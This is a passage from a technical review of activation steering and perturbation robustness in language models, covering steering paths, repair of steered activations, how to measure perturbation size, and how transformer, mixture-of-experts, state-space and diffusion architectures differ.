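Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along curved and straight paths for weekdays, months, letters and ages, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them, and then fitted a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in much the same way.

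The table shows how closely distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve before any steering, and then how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering (lower is better).

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
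| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The high correlations along the curve are less surprising than they look, because both curves join the answers in the same known order. Both distances therefore grow with the number of steps between two answers. If the steps are similar in length, the correlation will be high whatever order the two curves share.

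The steering results are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues tested 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. The jumps between non-neighbouring days on straight paths, which they call "teleportation", also occurred for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer. Averaged over the four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on straight paths as on curved ones.

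A loss of information about the day could explain much of this. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the model reads each day by an inner product. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the reading for Tuesday is 0.90 on the circle but only 0.20 on the straight line, which passes close to the centre. The straight path never gives a strong signal for the days in between, so later layers could work normally and still produce an uncertain answer.

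The curved path may also leave the natural set. If these questions produce separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays in web text, both paths cross empty space, but only the straight one produces disordered outputs. Whether the activation still carries a clear signal about the day would then matter more than whether it is in the natural set.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the fitted activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This supports the link between the curve and behaviour, but they searched only within the 32 leading principal components, so they couldn't have found good paths elsewhere.

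Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, made a similar comparison with a continuous quantity. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match that distribution. They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering reached a mean of 500 but made the spread much too wide, while steering along the fitted curve stayed closer to the target.

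But the unsteered model also predicted a wide spread when the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and it took about 300 tokens to settle. So a wide spread isn't necessarily a sign of failure. The straight path may have led to a state of uncertainty that the model also reaches naturally.

Both experiments test the route between two natural states, not what happens when steering goes far beyond the target, which is when text usually becomes repetitive. Wurgaft and colleagues also examined only the next token, so their results don't show how a whole passage would read.

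### Repairing steered activations

Luo and colleagues tested whether returning steered activations to the natural set restores fluency. After adding the steering vector, they added noise to the activation and denoised it with their diffusion model, as they had with the reconstructions, then passed the result to the next layer. The noise erases details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with values that are likely in natural activations.

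The repair made text more fluent at the same concept strength in three kinds of steering: along 500 SAE directions in Llama 8B, towards three personality traits, and towards positive or negative sentiment. In the SAE test, a language model scored fluency and concept strength from 0 to 2. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

In the sentiment test, unrepaired steering at 1.2 times the average activation length had the same fluency score as repaired steering at 1.6 times. The unrepaired text repeated the line about the good student, while the repaired text described a child's fascination with a story about a girl with a disability. But in one test with an "evil" persona, both versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, and the repaired answers still contained muddled sentences.

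These results are the best evidence for the manifold explanation, but the repair changes several things at once. Adding a vector 1.2 times as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes the activation 1.56 times as long. The diffusion model has seen only natural activations, so it probably restores a normal length, which makes it easier for later layers to change the activation's direction. Fresh noise at each token could also help break a repetitive loop. Just rescaling the steered activation, or just adding a little noise without removing it, would show how much of the improvement depends on a model of the natural set.

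Equal concept strength also means that a judge found the concept equally present in the text, so the repaired activation may not lie as far along the steering direction as the unrepaired one. If so, the repair may have worked partly by removing an excess of the concept.

### Steering into the next basin

Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and fails when the activation stops short of the second basin or overshoots it. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and helpful answers lay in different basins along the same direction. When the researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the first answer token's activation into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most later tokens' activations fell into that basin without further steering. A large push at one token can therefore produce a fluent answer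 if it ends in a suitable basin.

To measure the benefit of a well-chosen strength, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia from the average for Chinese Wikipedia at layer 16 and added the difference to activations from English text. They compared four ways of setting the strength:

- **Untuned:** add the difference as it is.
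- **Tuned:** use the one strength that gave the fewest non-Chinese tokens on 1,000 English activations.
- **Adaptive:** for each activation, find the neighbouring low-speed region in the steering direction and stop at its lowest point. If the only such region lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, don't steer.
- **Oracle:** for each activation, try many strengths and keep the best, which gives an upper limit.

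The table shows the share of most likely next tokens that were Chinese or clearly non-Chinese, for 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to one language.

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web text | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
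| Adaptive | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Adaptive steering beat tuned steering on both sources. For non-Chinese tokens, it closed about 9 per cent of the gap to the oracle on Wikipedia and 37 per cent on web text, which the researchers hadn't used for tuning. The basins therefore contain useful information about how far to steer, but adaptive steering achieved less than half of the possible improvement on either source.

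Part of the gain could come simply from adapting the strength to each activation. A vector of fixed length turns a short activation further than a long one, and the adaptive rule corrects for this. A rule that always rotated the activation by the same angle would be a good control. The test also checks only the script of a single token, so a Chinese token that makes no sense counts as a success. The test shows that basins help predict whether steering changes the language, but it doesn't show that overshooting them causes repetition.

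Results from another model suggest that overshooting isn't always harmful. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered Qwen 3.5-2B along the principal component that best separates English from Chinese. At layer 17, a push of three times the average distance between the two languages on that axis produced output that was 95 per cent Chinese characters, with a repetition rate of only 0.043. This push goes well past the average Chinese activation on that axis but may still end inside a wide basin.

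### The same distance in a random direction

Comparing a concept vector with a random vector of the same length can show whether the damage depends on direction as well as distance from the natural set. If the set is thin, a random vector points almost entirely away from it. A concept vector is derived from natural activations, so it probably points partly along the set. If distance alone caused the damage, the random vector should do at least as much harm as the concept vector.

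At moderate strengths, random vectors change the output much less than steering vectors of the same length. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav pushed activations along the language axis by five times the average English–Chinese distance, and 99.4 per cent of the output characters were Chinese. Random vectors of the same length gave 2.7 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the Chinese share from 89 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while random vectors left it at 86.6 per cent. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast in Gemma-2-9B-IT. A vector for analogies raised an overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, but random vectors of equal length didn't change it, even when the strength was doubled.

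These measures mainly show that random vectors don't produce the intended behaviour, so they could miss some general damage. But if leaving the natural set made the model break down, we should also have seen clear changes in its language or lower scores. The plateaus around natural activations explain why we didn't.

Random directions do have effects at higher strengths. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. One random direction lowered the measured share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. Compared with the random direction, steering towards social events at strength 16 raised the share by 23.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. The paper notes that one random direction can't represent all of them.

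The layer also matters. Srivastav found that random vectors in late layers of Llama 3.2 1B caused some drift between languages. In the final layers of both models, strong steering along the language axis led to repetition. No later layer can dampen the steering there, so it acts almost directly on the next-token scores.

### Too much concept, too little context

Repetition at the final layer can be explained simply, without a manifold. If we ignore normalisation, a fixed vector adds the same amount to a given token's score at every step. Suppose it adds 1.0 to one Chinese token and 0.8 to another for each unit of strength. The vector then multiplies the first token's probability relative to the second by 2.7 at strength 5 and by about 400 at strength 30. At that higher strength, the model outputs the same token at almost every step, whatever the text was about.

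Normalisation limits the size of the scores, but it also removes context. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and 1.6 times as long, normalisation leaves only 53 per cent of the original component. As the vector gets longer, the normalised activations of all steered tokens approach the same direction, so the model has less information about the prompt at those positions. Attention in later layers can recover some of it from earlier, unsteered tokens.

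This fits the observation in *What Can We Actually Steer?* that steered models often lose track of the prompt and show only the steered behaviour. However, a random vector removes just as much context, so it should do similar damage if lost context is the main cause. At moderate strengths it doesn't, so the concept vector must do something more, such as favouring particular tokens at every step.

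Interference with other features could add to the damage. A vector for honesty may overlap with features for formality or confession because these often occur in the same texts. An overlap of 0.1 is about six times what a random vector typically has in 4,096 dimensions. Under this explanation too, concept vectors should do more harm than random ones, but the harm should depend on which other features the vector overlaps with.

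Strong steering could spoil text by adding too much of the concept or by pushing activations too far, and these causes are hard to separate because they grow together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the position of activations along the concept direction, the length of the perturbation, and how natural the steered text is, as scored by the unsteered model. With one of its methods, SwFC, both position and length increased with the steering coefficient, so either could explain a fall in text quality. With two others, StTP and StMP, the position along the concept direction increased only slightly. Comparing the methods at equal perturbation length would help to show which cause is responsible.

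Distance from the natural set can't by itself explain why concept vectors and random vectors have different effects, and a model without a manifold fits the damage curves. However, Luo and colleagues' repair suggests that making activations more natural helps when the steering vector is very long. Most plausibly, steering adds too much along directions the model uses and obscures information from the context, while departures in other directions matter only once they are too large for later layers to compensate for.

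### Departures that mislead without spoiling the text

Leaving the natural set can also mislead researchers when the text looks fine. Researchers often steer a model to find out how it works. If the steered model gives the expected answer, they conclude that the model normally uses the direction they changed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this conclusion can be wrong.

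Its example is a small network with three units and two classes, A and B, where a positive total output means A. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. No natural activation turns it on. The A activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) give 0, and the B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) give −1 and −2. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit's value to 0.5. The network then outputs A, as intended, but only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural activation. Many steering vectors are computed from the same kind of average difference.

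An unusual activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. The paper extends the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. After the intervention, a signal of 0.8 makes the network answer C, although the same signal wouldn't have done so before. Tests that keep the signal below 0.75 would find nothing wrong.

Whether a departure from the natural distribution is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and an intervention changes its value from 3 to 1, producing a combination of values that never occurs naturally. The change doesn't affect a claim about the output, which stays the same, but it could undermine a claim about how an intermediate layer works. The paper found that three common methods (adding mean differences, SAE reconstruction and a search for causally relevant directions)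 all produce activations outside the natural distribution, but it doesn't offer a general way to tell which departures matter.

Distance from natural activations is also a poor guide to whether an intervention gave the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. The paper tested whether two common distance measures could identify which of the interventions that gave the expected answer had depended on a planted pathway. Their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task with gendered pronouns and never exceeded 0.62 on any task. A value below 0.5 means that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

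A test on later layers worked better. It forced later units back into the range they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of successful interventions at the final token depended on unusual activity in later layers. These interventions came from a search for directions that would change whether a verb was singular or plural, excluding those that normally carry this information.

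## How can fragility be compared across layers and architectures?

Researchers measure the size of perturbations in different units, and a layer that looks fragile in one unit can look robust in another. The result also depends on where in the model the experimenter adds the perturbation, which token they perturb and how they measure the damage. Published experiments offer solutions to most of these problems, and these solutions together form a usable procedure.

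### Four units for the same push

The simplest unit is the raw noise level σ. The experimenter adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the activation, as Fornasiere and colleagues do. In d dimensions, the resulting push δ has a length of about

‖δ‖ ≈ σ√d.

Relative size compares this length with the length of the activation a:

r = ‖δ‖ / ‖a‖.

The angle θ between the original and perturbed activations can be calculated from the perturbation's relative size r. If the perturbation is added at right angles to the activation, θ = arctan(r). If it rotates the activation without changing its length, r = 2 sin(θ/2).

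A fourth unit counts standard deviations along the direction of the push. If u is that direction and C is the covariance matrix of natural activations at the layer, the dose is

m = ‖δ‖ / √(uᵀCu).

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steers four chat models towards or away from risk, with doses measured in standard deviations of the activations' natural variation along the steering direction.

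For a model with d = 4,096, the table converts a raw noise level of 0.1 for a short and a long activation. The values in the last two rows hold if natural activations have the stated length and scatter around zero.

| Unit | Activation of length 20 | Activation of length 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw noise level | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of the push | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Relative size | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Angle | 18° | 2° |
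| Standard deviations, typical random direction | 20 | 2 |
| Standard deviations, principal component with 10% of the variance | 1 | 0.1 |

If the short activation comes from an early layer and the long one from a late layer, the late layer will look about ten times as robust, even if both layers respond identically to a rotation of the same angle. The experimenter would need a noise level of 1.0 to rotate the long activation by 18 degrees.

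Standard deviations can also mislead because their length depends on the direction. In this example, one standard deviation along the principal component is about 20 times as long as one along a random direction. Comparing equal doses therefore tests whether the model responds differently to equally unusual shifts, not whether it is more sensitive to one direction than to another. Relative size or angle is the better main unit for comparing fragility, with the dose reported alongside.

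### Where and how to push

A single measurement should start with a perturbation at an early layer, since plateaus sharpen with every layer after it. The measurement should end at the second-to-last layer because the last one behaves atypically, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note.

Measuring only a model's output doesn't allow a fair comparison of layers, because earlier perturbations pass through more layers before reaching it. In a 32-layer model, a perturbation at layer 2 passes through about 30 layers and one at layer 28 through only a few. Hahami and colleagues report that vectors injected into late layers barely influence Llama's answers, and they attribute this partly to later layers weakening the perturbation. But a vector injected late passes through fewer layers, so it should be weakened less than one injected early. Late activations are also longer, so a vector of fixed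 length changes their direction less, which could explain part of the result.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, avoid this problem in GPT-2 Large by moving the perturbation and the readout together, so the number of layers between them stays the same. Models of different depths are also hard to compare, because ten layers are 42 per cent of a 24-layer model but only 14 per cent of a 70-layer one. A comparison between them should therefore fix the number of layers in one test and the share of depth in another.

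Rotating an activation is better than adding a vector to it because rotation preserves the activation's length. Any length added stays in the residual stream, so the outputs of later layers change the activation's direction less. Addition is still worth testing as a check because steering normally adds a vector.

The number of pushed tokens matters too, because a push at every token also corrupts the information that attention could otherwise retrieve from earlier tokens. Pushing at many layers adds more disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues found a noise limit of 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B, with noise added after each of the model's 64 attention and MLP sublayers. Each noise vector has a length of 0.64. If later layers neither absorb nor amplify them, the 64 vectors add up to a length of about 5.1 at each token. A single push into the residual stream would need a noise level of 0.08 to reach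 that length.

### Baselines, thresholds and sample sizes

Isotropic directions alone are a poor baseline, so experiments should also include the covariance-matched directions that Lee and Heimersheim recommend. Using the difference between two natural activations as another direction allows a comparison with ordinary changes in the text.

Kocielnik and colleagues also use random directions to scale their results. They inject eight random vectors into each model at the same layers and strengths as the steering vectors, then divide each steering effect by the standard deviation of the random effects. They count an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the average random effect. This makes different tests comparable, but it would hide fragility. If random vectors had large effects in one model, its steering effects would look small. A study of fragility therefore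 has to report the effects of the random vectors themselves.

The threshold for damage is harder to choose. Giglemiani and colleagues separated different kinds of activation in GPT-2 small using a fixed distance, but a single threshold failed for Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim because sensitivity differed 70-fold between directions. If KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, that corresponds to about an 8-fold difference in the length needed to reach the same divergence.

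Setting a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller maximum response, works for comparing a mixture with its ingredients. It doesn't work for comparing models, because a direction with a maximum response of 2 and another with a maximum of 140 could both reach half their maximum at 30 degrees and look equally fragile. A threshold for comparing models should mean the same thing in each of them. It could be a fixed KL divergence, such as 0.1, or a tenth of the typical late-layer distance between two unrelated texts. The full response curve should accompany either threshold, because a plateau followed by a jump can cross it at the same angle as a steady rise.

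A reliable comparison needs enough texts and enough random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median response over 30 short texts, because its size varies greatly between texts. Much of this variation affects all directions alike, so they compare directions within each text. Even then, at some angles the response along a feature direction exceeded the response along a random direction in only 63 per cent of texts.

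More texts can't make up for too few directions. Perturbing the activations from a thousand texts in the same random direction gives a precise result for that direction only. A standard deviation estimated from eight random directions is uncertain by about a quarter. One hundred texts and 20 directions of each kind would be a reasonable minimum for comparing models.

Finally, the experimenter should confirm that a push of size zero reproduces the original output. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, ran a related check on models that had failed because of typos and other errors in their input. They replaced the activations in all layers with those from the clean text, which should have repaired every failure. This repaired only 60 per cent of failures in Gemma-2-9B and 67 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, so they treated their layer-by-layer results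 for these models as exploratory.

### Tokens with extreme lengths

Massive activations are extreme coordinates that often occur at the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

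*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate in Pythia-410M's activations on sixteen blocks of Wikipedia text was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. Each activation has 1,024 coordinates, so a noise level of 0.1 moves it by a distance of 3.2. This turns the first token's activation in that layer by about 0.01 degrees. Turning it by 45 degrees would take a noise level of about 550.

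Such a token also distorts averages. Suppose the other 511 tokens in a block have activations of length 50. Including the first token raises the average length to 84 but leaves the median at 50. An experimenter who scales perturbations to the average would therefore perturb ordinary tokens 68 per cent too strongly.

Massive activations affect comparisons between layers because only some layers have them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers. Normalisation turns them into nearly constant vectors, so a small perturbation barely changes the next block's input. The first token would therefore seem to become extremely robust to perturbations of a fixed size at one layer and lose this robustness near the end of the network.

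Changing the architecture can alter activation outliers without removing them. In a version of Pythia-410M with gates on the attention output, the largest coordinate was 378, about 1/46 of the original model's maximum. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the same first-token outlier reappeared inside that channel.

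Dropping the first token isn't always enough. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds attention sinks at punctuation marks and at common words such as "the" and "of". In hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute, the token with the largest activation also changes more often from layer to layer. It is safer to measure the length of every token's activation vector at every layer and analyse the extreme ones separately.

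### Measures of damage that disagree

How harmful a perturbation looks depends on what the experimenter measures. The clearest examples come from studies that corrupt the text instead of the activations. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30 per cent of the tokens or words in Wikipedia excerpts with random ones. Both changes altered GPT-2's generated text by almost the same amount, with scores of 0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prediction loss rose from 3.92 to 8.57 for random tokens and to only 7.38 for random words.

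Loss and the amount of change in the generated text can move in opposite directions. When Chan and colleagues increased the share of corrupted characters from 30 to 50 per cent, the generated text changed more, but the loss fell from 7.21 to 6.73.

Labiosa and colleagues found a similar conflict, in which Phi-3.5 was more robust than Llama 3 8B by hidden-state distance but more fragile by accuracy. They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens and measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted runs. With three kinds of typo, the distance in the final layer was 0.066 to 0.105 for Llama and 0.016 to 0.023 for Phi. Llama still solved 87 to 90 per cent of the maths problems it had solved without the typos, while Phi solved 60 to 72 per cent.

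The averaging could contribute to this conflict. If the average includes a massive first-token activation that both runs share, the similarity will be close to 1 even when the other tokens have changed considerably. Models with larger massive activations would then look more robust.

Even two measures of behaviour can give different results for the same steering vector. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed how the models described themselves by a median of 6.6 random-direction standard deviations, but changed their choices in risk-taking games by only 0.7. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed self-descriptions by 1.8 and choices by 42.1.

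Accuracy can also be misleading because a perturbed model may write longer answers and run out of room to finish them. One of Labiosa and colleagues' repairs appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when they gave the model enough room to finish.

A comparison should include the distance between the original and perturbed activations in a late layer, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions at the perturbed token, and performance on at least one task. A large distance with a small KL divergence suggests that the perturbation lies along directions that hardly affect the next token, although it may still affect later ones.

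### Where the model normalises

Most current transformers normalise the input to each attention and MLP part, an arrangement called Pre-LN. Two alternatives are

Post-LN: h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

Peri-LN: h_new = h + Norm(F(Norm(h))).

Post-LN resets the length of the residual stream after every addition. Peri-LN normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, but doesn't rescale the stream itself. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the typical size of a coordinate can grow at most linearly with depth under Peri-LN, while Pre-LN has no such limit. *Peri-LN* (2025) suggests that the rapid growth under Pre-LN shrinks each later sublayer's relative contribution and makes neighbouring layers' activations more similar.

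These differences would change how a push fades even if no layer responded to it. Suppose every layer's output is at right angles to the stream and unaffected by the push. With Pre-LN and 4.5 per cent growth per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, the push falls to 17 per cent of its original relative size after 40 layers. With Peri-LN, it falls to 30 per cent if each output is half as long as the starting activation. With Post-LN, it falls to about 1 per cent if each output is half as long as the current stream. The figures depend on the assumed output lengths, but they show that a push can nearly vanish without any learned correction.

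The existing experiments can't isolate the effect of normalisation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, which normalises both before and after each attention and MLP layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B, which normalises only before. Plateaus therefore don't require one particular placement, but any difference between the two models' plateaus could also come from their size, data or training.

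Labiosa and colleagues found similar results. In Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5, between a fifth and three fifths of the initial disturbance disappeared by the final layer. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, at most 5 per cent disappeared for most kinds of error. Phi-3.5 normalises only before each part of a layer, as Llama does, so the placement of normalisation can't explain the difference between the two groups. Model size may also matter, since the disturbance was 1.6 times as large in the last third of the layers as in the first third for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 4.1 times for Qwen2.5-14B.

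A better comparison would use models that differ only in this part of the design. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained and released suitable models in *DepthBench*. These cover ten designs, including Pre-LN, Peri-LN and two improved forms of Post-LN. Each main model has about 400 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens of the same text. Some designs have models at different depths, from 16 to 70 layers.

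Their own tests measured how well the models use extra layers. When they made Pre-LN models narrower and increased their depth from 16 to 32 layers, the prediction loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782. The same change lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 in models with hyper-connections, a design with several parallel residual streams. If the later layers of a deep Pre-LN model contribute little, they may also do little to correct a perturbation, and the number of remaining layers would then overstate how much the model can correct.

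Some of these designs make a push harder to define. With hyper-connections, the experimenter has to decide whether to push one stream or all of them. In another design, AttnRes, each layer's input is a fresh weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so a push to one layer's input reaches later layers only through the change in that layer's output. To imitate a push to an ordinary residual stream, the experimenter would have to alter the stored outputs that later layers read. The large models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs, so the problem isn't limited to small test models.

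### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in each layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A perturbation can change which experts the router selects, making the layer's output jump instead of changing smoothly.

Small amounts of noise change which experts the router selects. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) added slight Gaussian noise to the router's input in a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. The selections with and without noise had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either) of 0.650. For a model that selects eight experts, keeping six gives a similarity of 0.6 and keeping seven gives 0.78. *Variational Routing* (2026) added noise at one layer at a time in a similar Granite model, so that changes couldn't build up across layers, and found that the selection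 became sharply less stable from a noise scale of 0.005.

However, unstable routing does not necessarily make the output unstable. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studied the errors caused by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. In OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit storage changed the selected experts in 40 to 57 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran the compressed models with the original router scores, they found that routing caused only 7 to 15 per cent of the changes in the models' top choices.

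The router's narrow margins probably explain this. The typical gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one was 0.047 to 0.078, a preference of only 5 to 8 per cent for the selected expert. A small perturbation therefore tends to replace the lowest-scoring selected expert with one that scored almost as high.

With 8-bit storage, which causes much smaller errors, routing accounted for 48 to 66 per cent of the changed choices. Jumps between experts may therefore cause much of the slight damage that very small perturbations do. The quadratic formula for KL divergence could fail for these perturbations because it assumes a smooth response.

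*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) shows theoretically, in a simplified model, that specialised experts can tolerate noise better than a single dense network if the router sends each input to the right expert, but can do worse if it doesn't.

None of these results gives the angle at which a plateau ends. Compression changes the weights throughout the model, and the Granite tests measure only the selection of experts. Fixing the router scores would also work for activation pushes. Applying each push once with the routing free to change and once with the original routing would show how much of the response comes from selecting different experts.

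### State-space models

State-space models replace attention with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the model updates at every token. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares one such small model, Mamba-130M, with GPT-2 small. The average sensitivity of the output scores to a small change in the hidden states was 75.7 for Mamba and 17.6 for GPT-2. An estimate of the worst-case amplification across layers averaged 3,523 for Mamba and 251 for GPT-2.

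Mamba therefore looks 4 to 14 times as sensitive as GPT-2, but the figures appear to be in raw units, and Mohan and colleagues find that Mamba's outputs are much smaller than GPT-2's. If Mamba's hidden states were a quarter as long as GPT-2's, a perturbation of the same relative size would also be a quarter as long, and most of the 4-fold difference would disappear. The worst-case estimate also varies too much (a spread of 6,964 around its average) to support a precise ratio.

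They also removed parts of the hidden states linked to factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Mamba's perplexity rose by 46 to 475 per cent on nine kinds of fact, while GPT-2's fell on seven of them. This suggests that Mamba depends more heavily on particular directions, but it doesn't show how either model responds to perturbations in random directions.

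Angles can also mislead in comparisons between architectures. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between Mamba-130M's representations of different sentences, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees. A 40-degree rotation would be about 50 times the usual difference between sentences. Subtracting the average activation before measuring angles would help, as would dividing the perturbation's length by the typical distance between two natural activations. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) includes tests of robustness to perturbations, but it focuses on three Mamba models, so its results can't establish how they compare with transformers.

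A full comparison would also have to perturb Mamba's recurrent state. The influence of an earlier token on this state shrinks exponentially as the model processes more tokens. If the state keeps 90 per cent of a perturbation at each token, about 12 per cent remains after 20 tokens. A transformer stores information about each earlier token separately, so attention can still retrieve a perturbed entry at full strength. Mamba might therefore recover better than a transformer over a long text, even if its next-token predictions are more sensitive to perturbation.

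### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, writes one token after another. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two pairs of models of similar size under 32 combinations of type and amount of text noise. The table shows the results on maths problems.

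| Model | Type | Accuracy on clean text | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 62.5% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 46.0% | 47% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 19.0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 82.5% | 32% |

The diffusion model was more robust in the first pair and less robust in the second, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to text noise depends more on a model's weights than on its architecture. Dream's low starting accuracy makes its relative loss harder to interpret. In all four models, a linear classifier identified corrupted tokens from the hidden states with more than 93 per cent accuracy, so the models' failures don't come from a lack of information about the noise.

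*Beyond Autoregression* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It matched a diffusion model and an autoregressive model in size and training, then added noise to the weights of their linear layers. The autoregressive model's loss increased more. But weight noise affects every token and step in the same way, whereas an activation perturbation is applied once.

Diffusion models pose a timing problem that autoregressive models don't. In the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, LLaDA used 128 steps to write an answer. If the experimenter pushes an activation at one step and the model recomputes its activations at the next, the push has no lasting effect unless it changed a token that the model had fixed by then. A diffusion model could therefore seem robust because it recomputes its activations at each step, even if its layers have no plateaus. Measuring the response within the same step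 would test the layers themselves.

In diffusion language models, extreme tokens also need to be checked at every denoising step, because excluding one fixed position would miss attention sinks that move. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that sinks move to the right in LLaDA-8B as the model fills in the answer, and from right to left in Dream-7B.

### The missing comparison

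No published study appears to apply the same activation perturbations to matched models with different architectures. The models that Wang and colleagues released would be a good start because they cover several forms of normalisation and residual connection. Mixture-of-experts, state-space and diffusion models would need new versions trained on the same text, with similar compute and, where losses are comparable, similar prediction losses.

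The test itself would take little compute. For each model, the experimenter could use 100 texts and 40 random directions, half isotropic and half covariance-matched, with 12 rotation angles at each of five depths, for a total of 240,000 runs. With 50 tokens per text, the model would process 12 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used to train each of the 400-million-parameter models in *DepthBench*.

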